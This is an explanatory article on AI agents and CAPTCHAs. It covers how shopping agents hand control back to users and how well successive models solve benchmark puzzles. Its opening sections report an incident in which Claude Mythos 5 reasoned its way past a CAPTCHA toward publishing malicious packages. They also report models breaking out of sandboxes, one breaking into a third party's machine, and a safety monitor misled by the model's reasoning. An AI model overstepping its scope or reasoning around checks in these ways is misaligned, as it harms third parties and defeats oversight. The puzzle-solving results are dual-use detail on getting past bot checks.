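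The bot protection on PyPI's registration page briefly led the model to consider whether it should be doing this. At action 81 it noted that the protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it acknowledged that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated.

Anthropic's researchers later replayed the transcript up to action 81 and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. It added that registering an account wasn't the harmful act itself, and that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification. Because this was a replay, these answers are weak evidence of what the model intended in the original run, but they show how easily a model can promise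 to stop at a later check. In the original run it never stopped on its own, and the session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to behave as intended. It still judged that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. In its later, harsher assessment, Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it to biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and it showed what Anthropic defines as recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

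The charge of recklessness covers the whole course of action, especially the attack, and Anthropic makes no separate finding about the CAPTCHA. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable. On a shopping errand, the Chrome extension's rule about CAPTCHAs would also apply, and there would usually be a user to ask. The incident is better evidence of what a capable model may do when it has neither such a rule nor a user to ask. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for its own investigation, which matters because nearly all of the analysis so far is Anthropic's.

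### Why an agent might keep trying

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. If the reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, a model that meets an obstacle can stop and receive 0, or keep trying and receive p on average, where p is its probability of success. Persistence never scores worse than stopping, however small p is. If there is also a reward r for stopping properly, stopping scores better only when r is greater than p.

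This simple model also shows why developers can't reward stopping on every task. An agent that earned r for giving up would abandon every task where its chance of success was below r. Anthropic builds tasks that a legitimate blocker makes impossible, and rewards the agent only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the blocker.

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of these exercises and weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It trained one version with the exercises and a second without them, but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment results fell within normal variation, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. Anthropic doesn't blame the penalty for the incident, but a model trained to ask fewer questions could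 also learn to ask for help less often at CAPTCHAs, even though those requests are necessary.

A later experiment supports using the exercises. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of them. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that rewarding completion caused the problem. Some of Mythos 5's training tasks on simulated websites had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes guessed large numbers of passwords or bypassed logins. In a small share of these computer-use tasks, it excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the site was simulated. This behavior fell from about 0.65% of attempts early in training to 0.14% late in training, though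 it should have become more common if the rewards had encouraged it. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

Momentum within a single task may also be a factor. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% after three turns. If the effect carries over to shopping, an instruction at the start of an errand to stop at any CAPTCHA could be much less effective by checkout.

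### Do newer models stop more readily?

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, in simulations of similar situations. One simulation was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Others were ordinary software tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

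| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave the sandbox in software tasks | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Held back when placed at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan | 23% | 100% | about 85% |

The second row is the most relevant to shopping agents, because nobody had asked the models to attack anything. A model that stays inside its sandbox seems more likely to stop at a challenge on a website. But the improvement isn't uniform. When Anthropic placed the models at a similar decision point in another incident, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, while Mythos 5.1 held back about three times in four.

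The tests also have a basic weakness. In the hacking exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. None of the three tests measured whether a model asks for help at a CAPTCHA.

As agents become more skilled, they could hand control back less often, even if their judgement improves. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of a game called "I'm Not a Robot". An agent that can't solve a puzzle has a practical reason to ask its user, but once it can, only its instructions and training give it a reason to stop.

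### What a good handover involves

The agent first has to recognise the challenge and stop acting on the page. It's safer if the product enforces this separately from the model's own judgement. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a separate classifier checks proposed actions, and after it blocks three in a row, a dialog asks the user what to do. Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, but only 7% of another model's actions in a different incident, so the product also needs a good way to recognise when to step in. CAPTCHAs may be easier to recognise, since the product can look for known types.

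Websites can help by stating plainly what they want. Anthropic replayed the transcript of an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, with a notice added to the outside system's output saying that access was not permitted. The share of replays in which the model acted against that system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator of the exercise reduced the share to zero. These were replays of a hacking exercise, but they suggest that a message such as "the account holder must complete this step" might stop some agents that would treat an unexplained puzzle as part of the task.

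The product then has to preserve the session, including the cart and any completed forms, until the person takes over in the same browser. The challenge can also expire before then. Mythos 5's puzzle expired while the model was still working on it, and a customer who sees the notification after a meeting would have the same problem. A shop can keep the cart and issue a new puzzle when the customer arrives.

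The person also needs to know what the site is asking for and why the agent was there. OpenAI's documentation for its cloud browser has a sensible list of what to check before confirming, which covers the website and intended recipient, the item or reservation details, any change to the price or account, and the action ChatGPT proposes to take. If an online shop shows a puzzle before letting the agent in, an honest message might say only that the site is checking for a person and that nothing has been bought.

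The product should take these details from the page wherever it can, because an agent's own summary may be misleading. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor, another AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A customer who reads only the agent's message "quick verification needed to finish your order" could be misled in much the same way.

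While the person answers, the agent must not be able to answer for them. Takeover mode achieves this if the agent can't click or type until the person gives control back. The site can't detect any of this, so a shop that needs to know a person answered would have to get evidence from something the agent doesn't control, such as the customer's phone.

The person must also be able to say no, and the agent needs a way to accept that and end the task. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. In a separate replay, Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit every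 time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A shopping agent whose user declines a purchase should also be able to end the task, and it shouldn't look for another shop with fewer checks.

### Approving without reading

Even a well-designed handover fails if the person clicks through it. Suppose a customer reads a share r of the requests they receive and catches a wrong purchase 95% of the time when they do. The chance that a wrong purchase goes through is then

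1 − 0.95 × r

A customer who reads 90% of requests lets about 15% of wrong purchases through and one who reads 20% lets 81% through, but the shop receives the same approval from both.

People probably read requests less carefully as they receive more of them, and challenges add to the number. On the pizza errand, only the agent's last request, for the payment details, involved a decision about whether to buy. By then, a busier customer might have learned to go along with every request just to get the food ordered.

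Developers can reduce the number of approval requests, but then software decides which actions a person is asked about. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* says the extension's side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". In this mode, Claude works continuously, reviews each action for safety and pauses when something needs the user's approval. This should leave people with fewer and more important requests to read, but if the review misses a bad purchase, the user can't refuse it. Atlas's pause on financial sites has a different limit, because a user can watch the screen without checking the amount.

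A CAPTCHA is a particularly poor way to return a decision to the customer, because solving it takes attention away from the purchase. The customer can find every bus in a grid of pictures without looking at the cart. A shop that wants the customer to think about the order would do better to ask about it, for example by having the customer type in the total while the agent is locked out.

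## Have existing puzzles held up as models improved?

A puzzle can bring the customer back to the screen only if the agent fails it or declines to try. In May 2025, the best agent failed 60% of the puzzles in one public test set. By early 2026, newer models usually passed at least two of the puzzle types in that set, but several other types had stopped nearly every model that researchers tested on them in 2025.

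### Twenty types of puzzle in May 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. Researchers can't freely copy the commercial puzzles that websites use, so the team designed its own in the style of Google's reCAPTCHA and Arkose Labs' products, with pictures by artists or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tasks include adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order, sliding a piece into a gap and holding down a button. The team left out distorted text and simple picture classification because ordinary recognition software can already solve those.

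The paper also proposes a measure of how much work a puzzle takes, called reasoning depth. People solved a sample of the puzzles and described each step as they went, with the help of a checklist of basic operations such as finding an object, planning an order, clicking a target or noticing that the page has changed. The depth of a puzzle T is the number of steps it needs:

D(T) = Σᵢ 𝟙[sᵢ ∈ S_T]

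Here S_T is the set of steps needed to solve T, and each step sᵢ in that set adds 1 to the depth. Clicking on a fox has a depth of 2, because the visitor has to find the fox and then click it. Averaged over the people who counted the steps, the puzzles had a mean depth of 2.94 (standard deviation 0.92), so most take two to four steps.

Models counted more steps than people did. In a puzzle that involved clicking icons in order, a person counted three steps and OpenAI's o3 counted five, because o3 listed memorising the sequence and checking the page after each click as separate steps.

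Nine models then attempted each type once using Browser Use, open-source software that lets a model operate a web browser. People passed 93.3% of the time, and o3, the best agent, passed 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 25%, and the other six passed 20% or less. Spending more didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o1 cost about $95 to run and passed 5%, while o3 cost $66.

Luo and colleagues describe three ways o3 failed. When asked to place a dot at the end of a path, it had the right idea but kept clicking near the middle. In the sliding puzzle, it identified the goal but couldn't line up the piece. In an object-matching puzzle, it relied on file names and text in the page's code instead of the pictures.

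With one attempt per type, 40% means eight passes out of 20. Treating those attempts as random draws gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%. The paper's breakdown by type doesn't quite match its scores. It lists seven types that o3 solved, though 40% implies eight, and five that o1 solved, though 5% implies one. The breakdown is still a useful rough guide to which puzzles were hard.

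### What had fallen by early 2026

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, first published December 2025) retested 18 of the 20 puzzle types, using 378 puzzles from a larger version of the same collection. It tested seven model setups, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given the picture and the instruction and returned an answer, without operating a web page. The average pass rate was 42.3%, and GPT-5 did best with 59.4%.

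| Puzzle type | Agents that solved it in May 2025, out of nine | Average pass rate in *COGNITION* |
|---|---|---|
| Select Animal | 9 | Above 60% |
| Path Finder | 2 | Above 60% |
| Bingo | 2 | Above 40% |
| Dart Count | 1 | Above 40% |
| Coordinates | 0 | Above 40% |
| Connect Icon | 0 | Above 40% |
| Misleading Click | 0 | Above 40% |
| Patch Select | 3 | Below 20% |
| Rotation Match | 1 | Below 20% |
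| Dice Count, Place Dot, Click Order, Pick Area | 0 for each | Below 20% for each |

The task in the third column was easier than the one in the second, because the models didn't have to click or drag anything. Even so, models gave correct answers to three kinds of puzzle that no agent had solved a few months earlier.

In early 2026 Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Open CaptchaWorld, tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 as agents. Both passed Select Animal 100% of the time, but this puzzle type was never much of an obstacle, since all nine agents had already solved it in May 2025.

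Bingo is better evidence of a change. The visitor has to swap two cells in a grid of pictures to complete a line. In May 2025 only two Claude models solved it, while o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. The newer models from OpenAI and Google passed 80–90% of the time on their default thinking settings. If people pass Bingo at their average rate for the whole set, 93.3%, a pass now multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by 1.04 to 1.17, so a shop learns almost nothing from it. The models in COGNITION already did fairly well on Bingo, so it had probably lost most of its value before the end of 2025.

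Liu and colleagues conclude that the security of current CAPTCHAs has "effectively collapsed". Their scores for Bingo and Select Animal support this for those kinds of puzzles, but don't show that the types at the bottom of the table had been broken too. The team was also arguing for its own replacement puzzles.

### Why these puzzles fell

Liu and colleagues attribute the change to the structure of the puzzles, most of which break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time. In Bingo, an agent that has read the grid correctly has only a few possible swaps to consider and can test each against the rule before clicking. Making a swap then takes two clicks and a press of the submit button. The page also gives immediate feedback.

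An agent that notices its mistakes and retries can pass a puzzle much more often without getting better at the individual steps. Suppose a puzzle has three steps and an agent gets each one right 74% of the time. If one mistake is fatal, it passes 0.74³ of the time, or about 40%. If it notices every mistake and can retry each step once, its chance per step rises to 1 − 0.26², or about 93%, and it passes the puzzle about 81% of the time. An agent that can't recheck its work but gets each step right 97% of the time would pass about 91% of the time. (These figures are invented, and real mistakes won't be independent.) Modest improvements in reading a screen or clicking accurately can therefore turn a puzzle that agents usually fail into one they usually pass, perhaps within a single generation of models.

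Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the main reason models pass these older puzzles. When Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on them, it tended to take slightly more steps on the page but write less reasoning for the types it passed more often. They interpret the extra reasoning on the harder types as a sign of uncertainty. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some puzzles confuse models in a way that more reasoning doesn't fix.

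Reasoning depth doesn't identify those puzzles very well, because it counts the steps without measuring how hard each one is. Place Dot held up better than Bingo, even though it requires only one click. In Bingo, an agent can compare the grid's cells one by one, but in Place Dot it has to follow the whole path correctly before it knows where the dot belongs.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of difference by altering Select Animal. In the original, the solver picked the square containing a given animal, and GPT-5 succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the altered version, the solver had to click every visible eye of the animal to within 15 pixels. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23% and the open model Qwen3-VL scored 20%. Some models clicked on a second eye when the animal was in profile and only one was visible. Recognising the animal was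 evidently no longer the difficult part. Wang and colleagues argue that people would find the new version easy, but a website would want to measure how many people pass before relying on that, especially among visitors on small phone screens.

### The types that lasted longest

Average success rates stayed below 20% for six puzzle types in COGNITION: adding up dice, placing a dot at the end of a path, clicking the largest region, clicking icons in order, selecting the squares of a picture that contain an object, and matching a rotation. Most require an exact position or count.

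GPT-5's written explanations suggest that it usually understood these tasks. In one dice puzzle, it added its numbers correctly but had misread the dice, so it answered 92 instead of 69. In a dot puzzle, it described a sensible way to trace the route but then clicked more than 700 pixels from the end. When it had to click icons in order, it typically named the right order but missed the icons, by about 40 to 300 pixels in one example.

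Wang and colleagues checked the pattern on 80 puzzles from other sources. The seven model setups failed all 140 attempts at counting holes, and succeeded in 6 of 210 at counting symbols and 17 of 210 at matching objects by their relations. The team picked these puzzles because they shared features with the hard types, so the results are better evidence for the explanation than for how common such puzzles are.

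Rotation Match looks weaker than the rest. GPT-5 scored 0% on it in the main test but 50% in a variant, and Wang and colleagues expect better models to defeat it completely. Their description of the dice puzzle as "effectively unsolvable" is too strong. With about 20 puzzles per type, a model that scores zero could still have a true pass rate of up to about 14%. In another experiment, which allowed up to three tries per session, GPT-5 solved a dice puzzle in one of five sessions.

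The other large comparison from 2025 includes pass rates for people on every type. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-Bench*, assembled 20 types of puzzle with 4,000 test items, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples of each type. The factor is again the human pass rate divided by the model's:

| Type in *MCA-Bench* | People | Trained model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel selection | 80.5% | 97.5% | 0.83 |
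| Choosing squares in a 3×3 grid | 88% | 96% | 0.92 |
| Sliding block | 74% | 36% | 2.1 |
| Full-image grid selection | 74% | 35% | 2.1 |
| Rotation | 76% | 28% | 2.7 |
| Classic distorted characters | 92% | 32% | 2.9 |
| Arithmetic selection | 78% | 2.5% | 31 |
| Jigsaw with swapped pieces | 80.5% | 1.5% | 54 |

The model beat people on seven of the 20 puzzle types, so a correct answer on those is slight evidence that the visitor is a machine. The jigsaw and the arithmetic puzzle separated people from the model very well. The model's small size doesn't fully explain this, since ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, solved no more than 1% of the jigsaws in two tries.

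In MCA-Bench, the model solved the 3×3 picture grid easily but had much more trouble selecting squares across one full image. COGNITION found a similar difference between choosing among pictures and selecting parts of one picture. Two grid puzzles that look almost the same to a website's customers might therefore give the site quite different levels of protection.

Old-fashioned distorted characters held up surprisingly well, even though Luo and colleagues had excluded distorted text as too easy. It would be a mistake to bring them back on this evidence, because the trained model saw images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have blurred the letters, and it read distorted whole words 98.5% of the time.

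Wu and colleagues also found that people's success on the sliding block rose from 74% to 98% with a second try, while the trained model stayed at 36.5% even with five. Five independent tries at 36% each would have produced a success about 89% of the time. The model seems to have repeated its mistakes, so calculations that assume independent tries can greatly overstate how much retries help an agent. But this may depend on whether the agent gets the same puzzle again or a new one. In COGNITION, which drew another puzzle for each try, GPT-5's success within three tries averaged 24% across nine hard types, close to the 21% expected if tries were independent. If a website issues new puzzles, it is safer to assume that retries help agents about as much as independent tries would.

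### How far the scores can be compared

| Published | Test | Best score by an agent or model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Open CaptchaWorld*: 20 types, one puzzle each, in a browser | 40% (o3) | 93% |
| June 2025 | *MCA-Bench*: 20 types, 4,000 items | 64% (trained Qwen model) | 86% |
| December 2025 | *COGNITION*: 18 types, 378 puzzles, answers only | 59% (GPT-5) | 80–90% (earlier studies of paid solvers) |
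| Early 2026 | Liu and colleagues: Select Animal, in a browser | 100% (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2) | No separate figure |
| Early 2026 | Liu and colleagues: Bingo, in a browser | 80–90% (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2) | No separate figure |

The MCA-Bench figures are simple averages over its 20 types. Most rows in the table measure different things, so the rise from 40% to 100% doesn't show steady progress. The early-2026 scores cover individual types that had become easy, while the 2025 scores are averages that include the hardest types. Some improvement is believable because models from the same two developers went from failing Bingo to solving it, but the size of the improvement across all puzzles is unknown.

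Agents may be able to beat Wang and colleagues' answers-only scores, which the researchers consider a ceiling because using a mouse can't correct a mistake in perception. Operating the page gives an agent more chances to fail, but it also lets the agent see the result of an action and correct itself. In May 2025, o3 solved the rotation puzzle in a browser, and later that year GPT-5 scored 0% on that type without one. o3's single success could have been luck, but it's enough to make the ceiling uncertain.

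The software around a model can also change its score. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 135 of their new puzzles, using three different agent programs. It solved none with one program, two with another and six with the third. Those gaps are small, but the puzzles were designed to defeat agents. The software might matter more on puzzles that a model can sometimes solve, so it could explain part of the difference between two rows of the table.

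The small number of puzzles also makes the scores imprecise. If each newer model attempted ten Bingo puzzles and solved nine, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. That whole range is still far above what o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved, but a shop couldn't tell whether a pass is weak evidence that a customer is human or almost no evidence.

Finally, Luo and colleagues published their puzzles in May 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came out, so either model may have seen the pictures or answers in training. If it memorised them, its score would exaggerate how well it does on a website with new pictures. Testing the models on new puzzles of the same types would settle this. Whatever the result, these types probably won't keep stopping agents, because *CaptchaArena* (2026) offers a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. A type that agents can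 learn from examples also fails to meet von Ahn and colleagues' requirement that a CAPTCHA still work when its design is public.

### Models from 2026

No one appears to have published a retest of these puzzles with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the results for the six hard types come from models at least a generation old. A website shouldn't assume that current models still fail them.

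Tests from earlier in 2026 gave mixed results. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compared models on puzzle types taken from real services and found that Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, ahead of models trained specifically to solve CAPTCHAs. But *HLL* (2026), published in June, found that eight leading agents were still unreliable on another set of interactive CAPTCHAs, and that their results varied sharply by type. Neither paper shows whether agents can now solve the dice or dots puzzles.

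"I'm Not a Robot", a game by the independent developer Neal Agarwal, has 48 levels that parody human-verification tests. On 7 September 2026 Sharif Shameem, who works at OpenAI, posted a video on X and wrote that GPT-6 Astra had beaten them all. According to unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026), the model made no mistakes and used the game's normal interface. Lausson (2026), in *I'm Not a Robot*, and the Korean broadcaster SBS, in *AI, 48단계 '인간 증명' 테스트 통과…로봇 구별 무력화*, both attribute the claim to an OpenAI engineer. The coverage in three languages therefore relies on one employee of the company that makes the model, and nobody independent seems to have repeated the run.

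Even if the claim is true, it's hard to turn into a pass rate because the posts and articles don't establish how many runs Astra needed. Finishing the game also doesn't prove that a program solved the puzzles. Unwire.hk reports that another AI assistant completed all 48 levels in March 2026 by altering the game's code. Astra's run would be more impressive if it used the normal interface, because the levels include parking a car, playing chess and keeping up with a dance game.

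SBS describes most of the levels as tests that websites use, but one level is chess against Deep Blue, which a shop is unlikely to ask of its customers. The game as a whole is also hard for people. One commenter on Schneier's post about the claim couldn't get past level 4, which involves picking out vegetables. A real CAPTCHA has to be easy for most visitors, so some of these levels wouldn't qualify even if agents failed them.

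The claim makes it harder to believe that the best models still can't manage exact clicking and timing. But Claude Mythos 5 got stuck for a while on an ordinary odd-one-out picture puzzle. The two cases involve different models and a handful of puzzles, and they are compatible, since a model could finish a long game on one attempt and still sometimes fail a simple puzzle. To learn how often that happens, someone would have to run the current models many times on new puzzles of the six hard types and test people on the same ones.

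## Can new puzzles be built that current agents fail?

They can, but the advantage may not last long. In early 2026 Liu and colleagues, who found that agents pass Bingo 80–90% of the time, published 27 new types of puzzle called Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. People passed 98.8% of the puzzles, and the best agent passed 5.9%. By September, a model trained partly on CAPTCHAs was passing 54.5% of the puzzles in 15 of those types, according to *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (Shen, Meng and colleagues, 2026).

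### Five weaknesses

The team started with tasks where earlier research had found a wide gap between people and agents, then built families of puzzles around five weaknesses.

Some puzzles require the visitor to work out a three-dimensional scene from a flat picture. In Mirror, the visitor compares several mirror images with a reference object and selects the ones that can't be its reflection.

Others spread the evidence over time, so no single screenshot contains the answer. Structure From Motion shows moving dots in each cell of a grid. The visitor selects the cells in which the dots move as if attached to the same solid shape.

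The answer to a counting puzzle must be exactly right. In Hole Counting, the solver counts the holes in a set of shapes (a capital B has two). An agent that reads each shape correctly 90% of the time would read 15 in a row correctly only about 21% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

Box Folding tests memory. The visitor sees the flat net of a cube and has to pick the finished cube it makes, which requires remembering where some faces have gone while folding the others. The page never shows the half-folded box, so an agent has to keep it in its workspace (xₜ in the first section).

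Finally, some puzzles make a decision hard to carry out. In Static Jigsaw, the visitor drags pieces into place. An agent may work out where a piece belongs but click instead of dragging, or drop the piece in the wrong spot.

| Puzzle | Weakness | People | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Scene structure | 90% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| Structure From Motion | Evidence spread over time | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
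| Hole Counting | Exact counts | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Box Folding | Remembered state | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Static Jigsaw | Turning a decision into an action | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted only five puzzles per family, so a 20% pass rate means they passed one. The weakness labels are also approximate, because 16 of the 27 families target more than one weakness.

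### Making and filtering the puzzles

A program generates the puzzles in 25 of the families. It varies the contents and layout, and it derives each answer from the same rules that produce the picture, so nobody has to label the puzzles. People made the puzzles for the other two families, Mirror and Shadow Plausible, by hand.

The team first checked that each candidate family worked and had clear instructions. It then made a pilot set, with 20 puzzles for each generated family. It kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of the pilot puzzles and people passed more than 90% of a random sample of ten.

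With ten puzzles, scoring "more than 90%" requires solving all ten. People with a true pass rate of 85% would still do so about one time in five, so the filter can't guarantee that ordinary customers will find a puzzle family easy.

The 27 surviving families supplied a main test set of 519 puzzles and a smaller set of 135, with five from each family.

### How people and agents did

The 98.8% comes from 268 attempts by people with a background in computer science, who took 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background passed 85.2% of 216 attempts, and they are probably more like a shop's customers. The test is useful at either pass rate. When the agent is GPT-5.2, a pass multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by about 14 using the second group's rate, compared with 17 using the first group's.

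All the agents in the main comparison used Browser Use to operate the page. The numbers of passes below follow from the published scores for each family:

| Model | Puzzles attempted | Passes | Published pass rate | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | $3,122 | $390 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | 3.2% | $6.50 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | $224 | $56 |
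| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $50 | $8.35 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $27 | $4.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | 0.9% | $28 | $5.66 |

(Gemini 3 Flash's 14 passes are 2.7% of 519. The published 3.2% gives every family equal weight, including the two small ones.)

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ran on the smaller set because they were slow and expensive at high reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 sometimes took up to an hour on a single step. Eight passes out of 135 are consistent with a true pass rate from 3% to 11%.

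More reasoning helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash passed 0.6% of the puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, then 1.9%, 2.5% and 3.2% as the team raised its reasoning to about 18,500 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly at seeing and acting, and that longer reasoning doesn't fix this.

They also found almost no correlation between a family's pass rate and how many steps or tokens the agent used. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini 3 Flash scored zero on 19 of the 27 families, and a pass rate that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with steps or tokens.

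Changing the agent software didn't help Claude Opus 4.5 much either. In the comparison of three agent programs mentioned earlier, its pass rates ranged from 0% to 4.4%. The ranking of the three programs isn't reliable, because with Browser Use it passed 1.5% in this comparison and 3.0% in the main one. That difference is only two puzzles and could come from the reasoning setting or from luck.

### What the filter does to the scores

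Gemini 3 Flash's score of 3.2% is partly a result of the filter, which removed puzzle families that the model could solve. The score therefore doesn't show that a newly invented puzzle would usually defeat an agent. To judge that, we would need to know how many candidate families the filter removed.

The other five models played no part in the filtering, so their failures are better evidence. Their results also show that puzzles that stop one model don't always stop another. GPT-5.2 passed at least one puzzle in seven families, including five where Gemini 3 Flash had scored zero.

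Static Jigsaw is the clearest exception. Claude Opus 4.5 passed three of its five puzzles, while the other models passed none. Liu and colleagues call a 50% machine pass rate a critical failure, so by that standard Static Jigsaw may already have failed when they published it. Five puzzles are too few to tell, since the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

The filter also can't distinguish a puzzle that is far beyond a model's ability from one the model narrowly fails. In Red Dot, the visitor has to click on red dots as they appear, before time runs out. Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of these puzzles, well below the 30% limit. The team then gave it a hint for each puzzle family, written by Gemini 3 Pro with access to the puzzle's code, and its pass rate on Red Dot rose to 100%.

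Across all the families, hints raised the average from 3.2% to 6.4%, and Red Dot accounts for the whole increase. On the other 26 families, the model passed 13 puzzles with hints and 14 without. This is good evidence that the agent's failures on most families weren't due to lacking a simple piece of advice. But Red Dot's 15% gave no sign of how much hints would help, so a low score alone is weak evidence that a puzzle will stay hard.

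Animation raises a similar doubt. Ten of the families use moving images, and GPT-5.2 failed all 50 of their puzzles in the smaller set. It passed eight of the 85 puzzles in the remaining families, or 9.4%. The agents received a screenshot at each step, and Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *TuringSpace* that screenshots can't convey some of the animation and timing in these puzzles. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the software didn't give the model enough information. These failures still help a shop keep agents out today, but a change in the software could eliminate them without any improvement in the model.

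### Is an attack too expensive?

Liu and colleagues describe automated attacks on their puzzles as "financially ruinous" whatever the attacker's budget. That description fits GPT-5.2, which cost about $23 per attempt and $390 per successful attempt, far more than the $100 profit an attacker might make by buying a console and reselling it.

It doesn't fit Gemini 3 Flash. At $6.50 for 519 puzzles, an attempt costs just over a cent and a pass costs 46 cents. In a repeat run, the model's scores imply 17 passes, which would lower the cost per pass to about 38 cents. (Even if the $6.50 covered only the smaller set, a pass would cost less than $2.) A scalper could easily afford this, but someone creating thousands of free email accounts might not.

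Some models cost more partly because they reasoned at length and rarely succeeded, but both could change. On the newer TuringSpace puzzles, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of any model and used only 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and passed 32%.

Time is probably a better defence than money. Liu and colleagues report that models with high reasoning settings needed 16 to 77 minutes for a complex puzzle. A site could give customers several minutes before the puzzle expires and still stop an agent that slow. But like the cost, this protection depends on the model being slow.

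### Illusions and spatial puzzles

Two designs from 2025 were meant to separate people from models in other ways. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to blend something into a picture, such as a landmark into a forest scene, so that a person can still make it out. The visitor chooses the correct description of the hidden content from four options. The other three describe the scene that conceals it, and some are long enough to be tempting.

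GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to name the hidden content in any of 30 images. When they had to choose from a set of options, they always picked a decoy, often the longest description. Of 23 people, 20 passed on their first attempt. Most of those who failed recognised a television character but didn't know its name.

Guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time, so with a score of 0%, the decoys evidently exploited a habit of those two models that a later model might not share. GPT-4o was also closer to success than its score suggests. When told to reason step by step, it could make out the shape of a hidden character but couldn't name it. No retest on newer models seems to have been published, and the two tested are now several generations old.

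*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces seven types of multiple-choice puzzle that test spatial reasoning, such as working out the sun's direction or matching an unfolded shape to a solid. A program generates the puzzles and rejects scenes in which objects overlap or more than one answer would be right. Of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 31.0% of 1,050 puzzles correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29.0% right, compared with 55.3% on a set of images from Google's reCAPTCHA.

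Random guessing would pass 21.4%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share it really solves is

(pass rate − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

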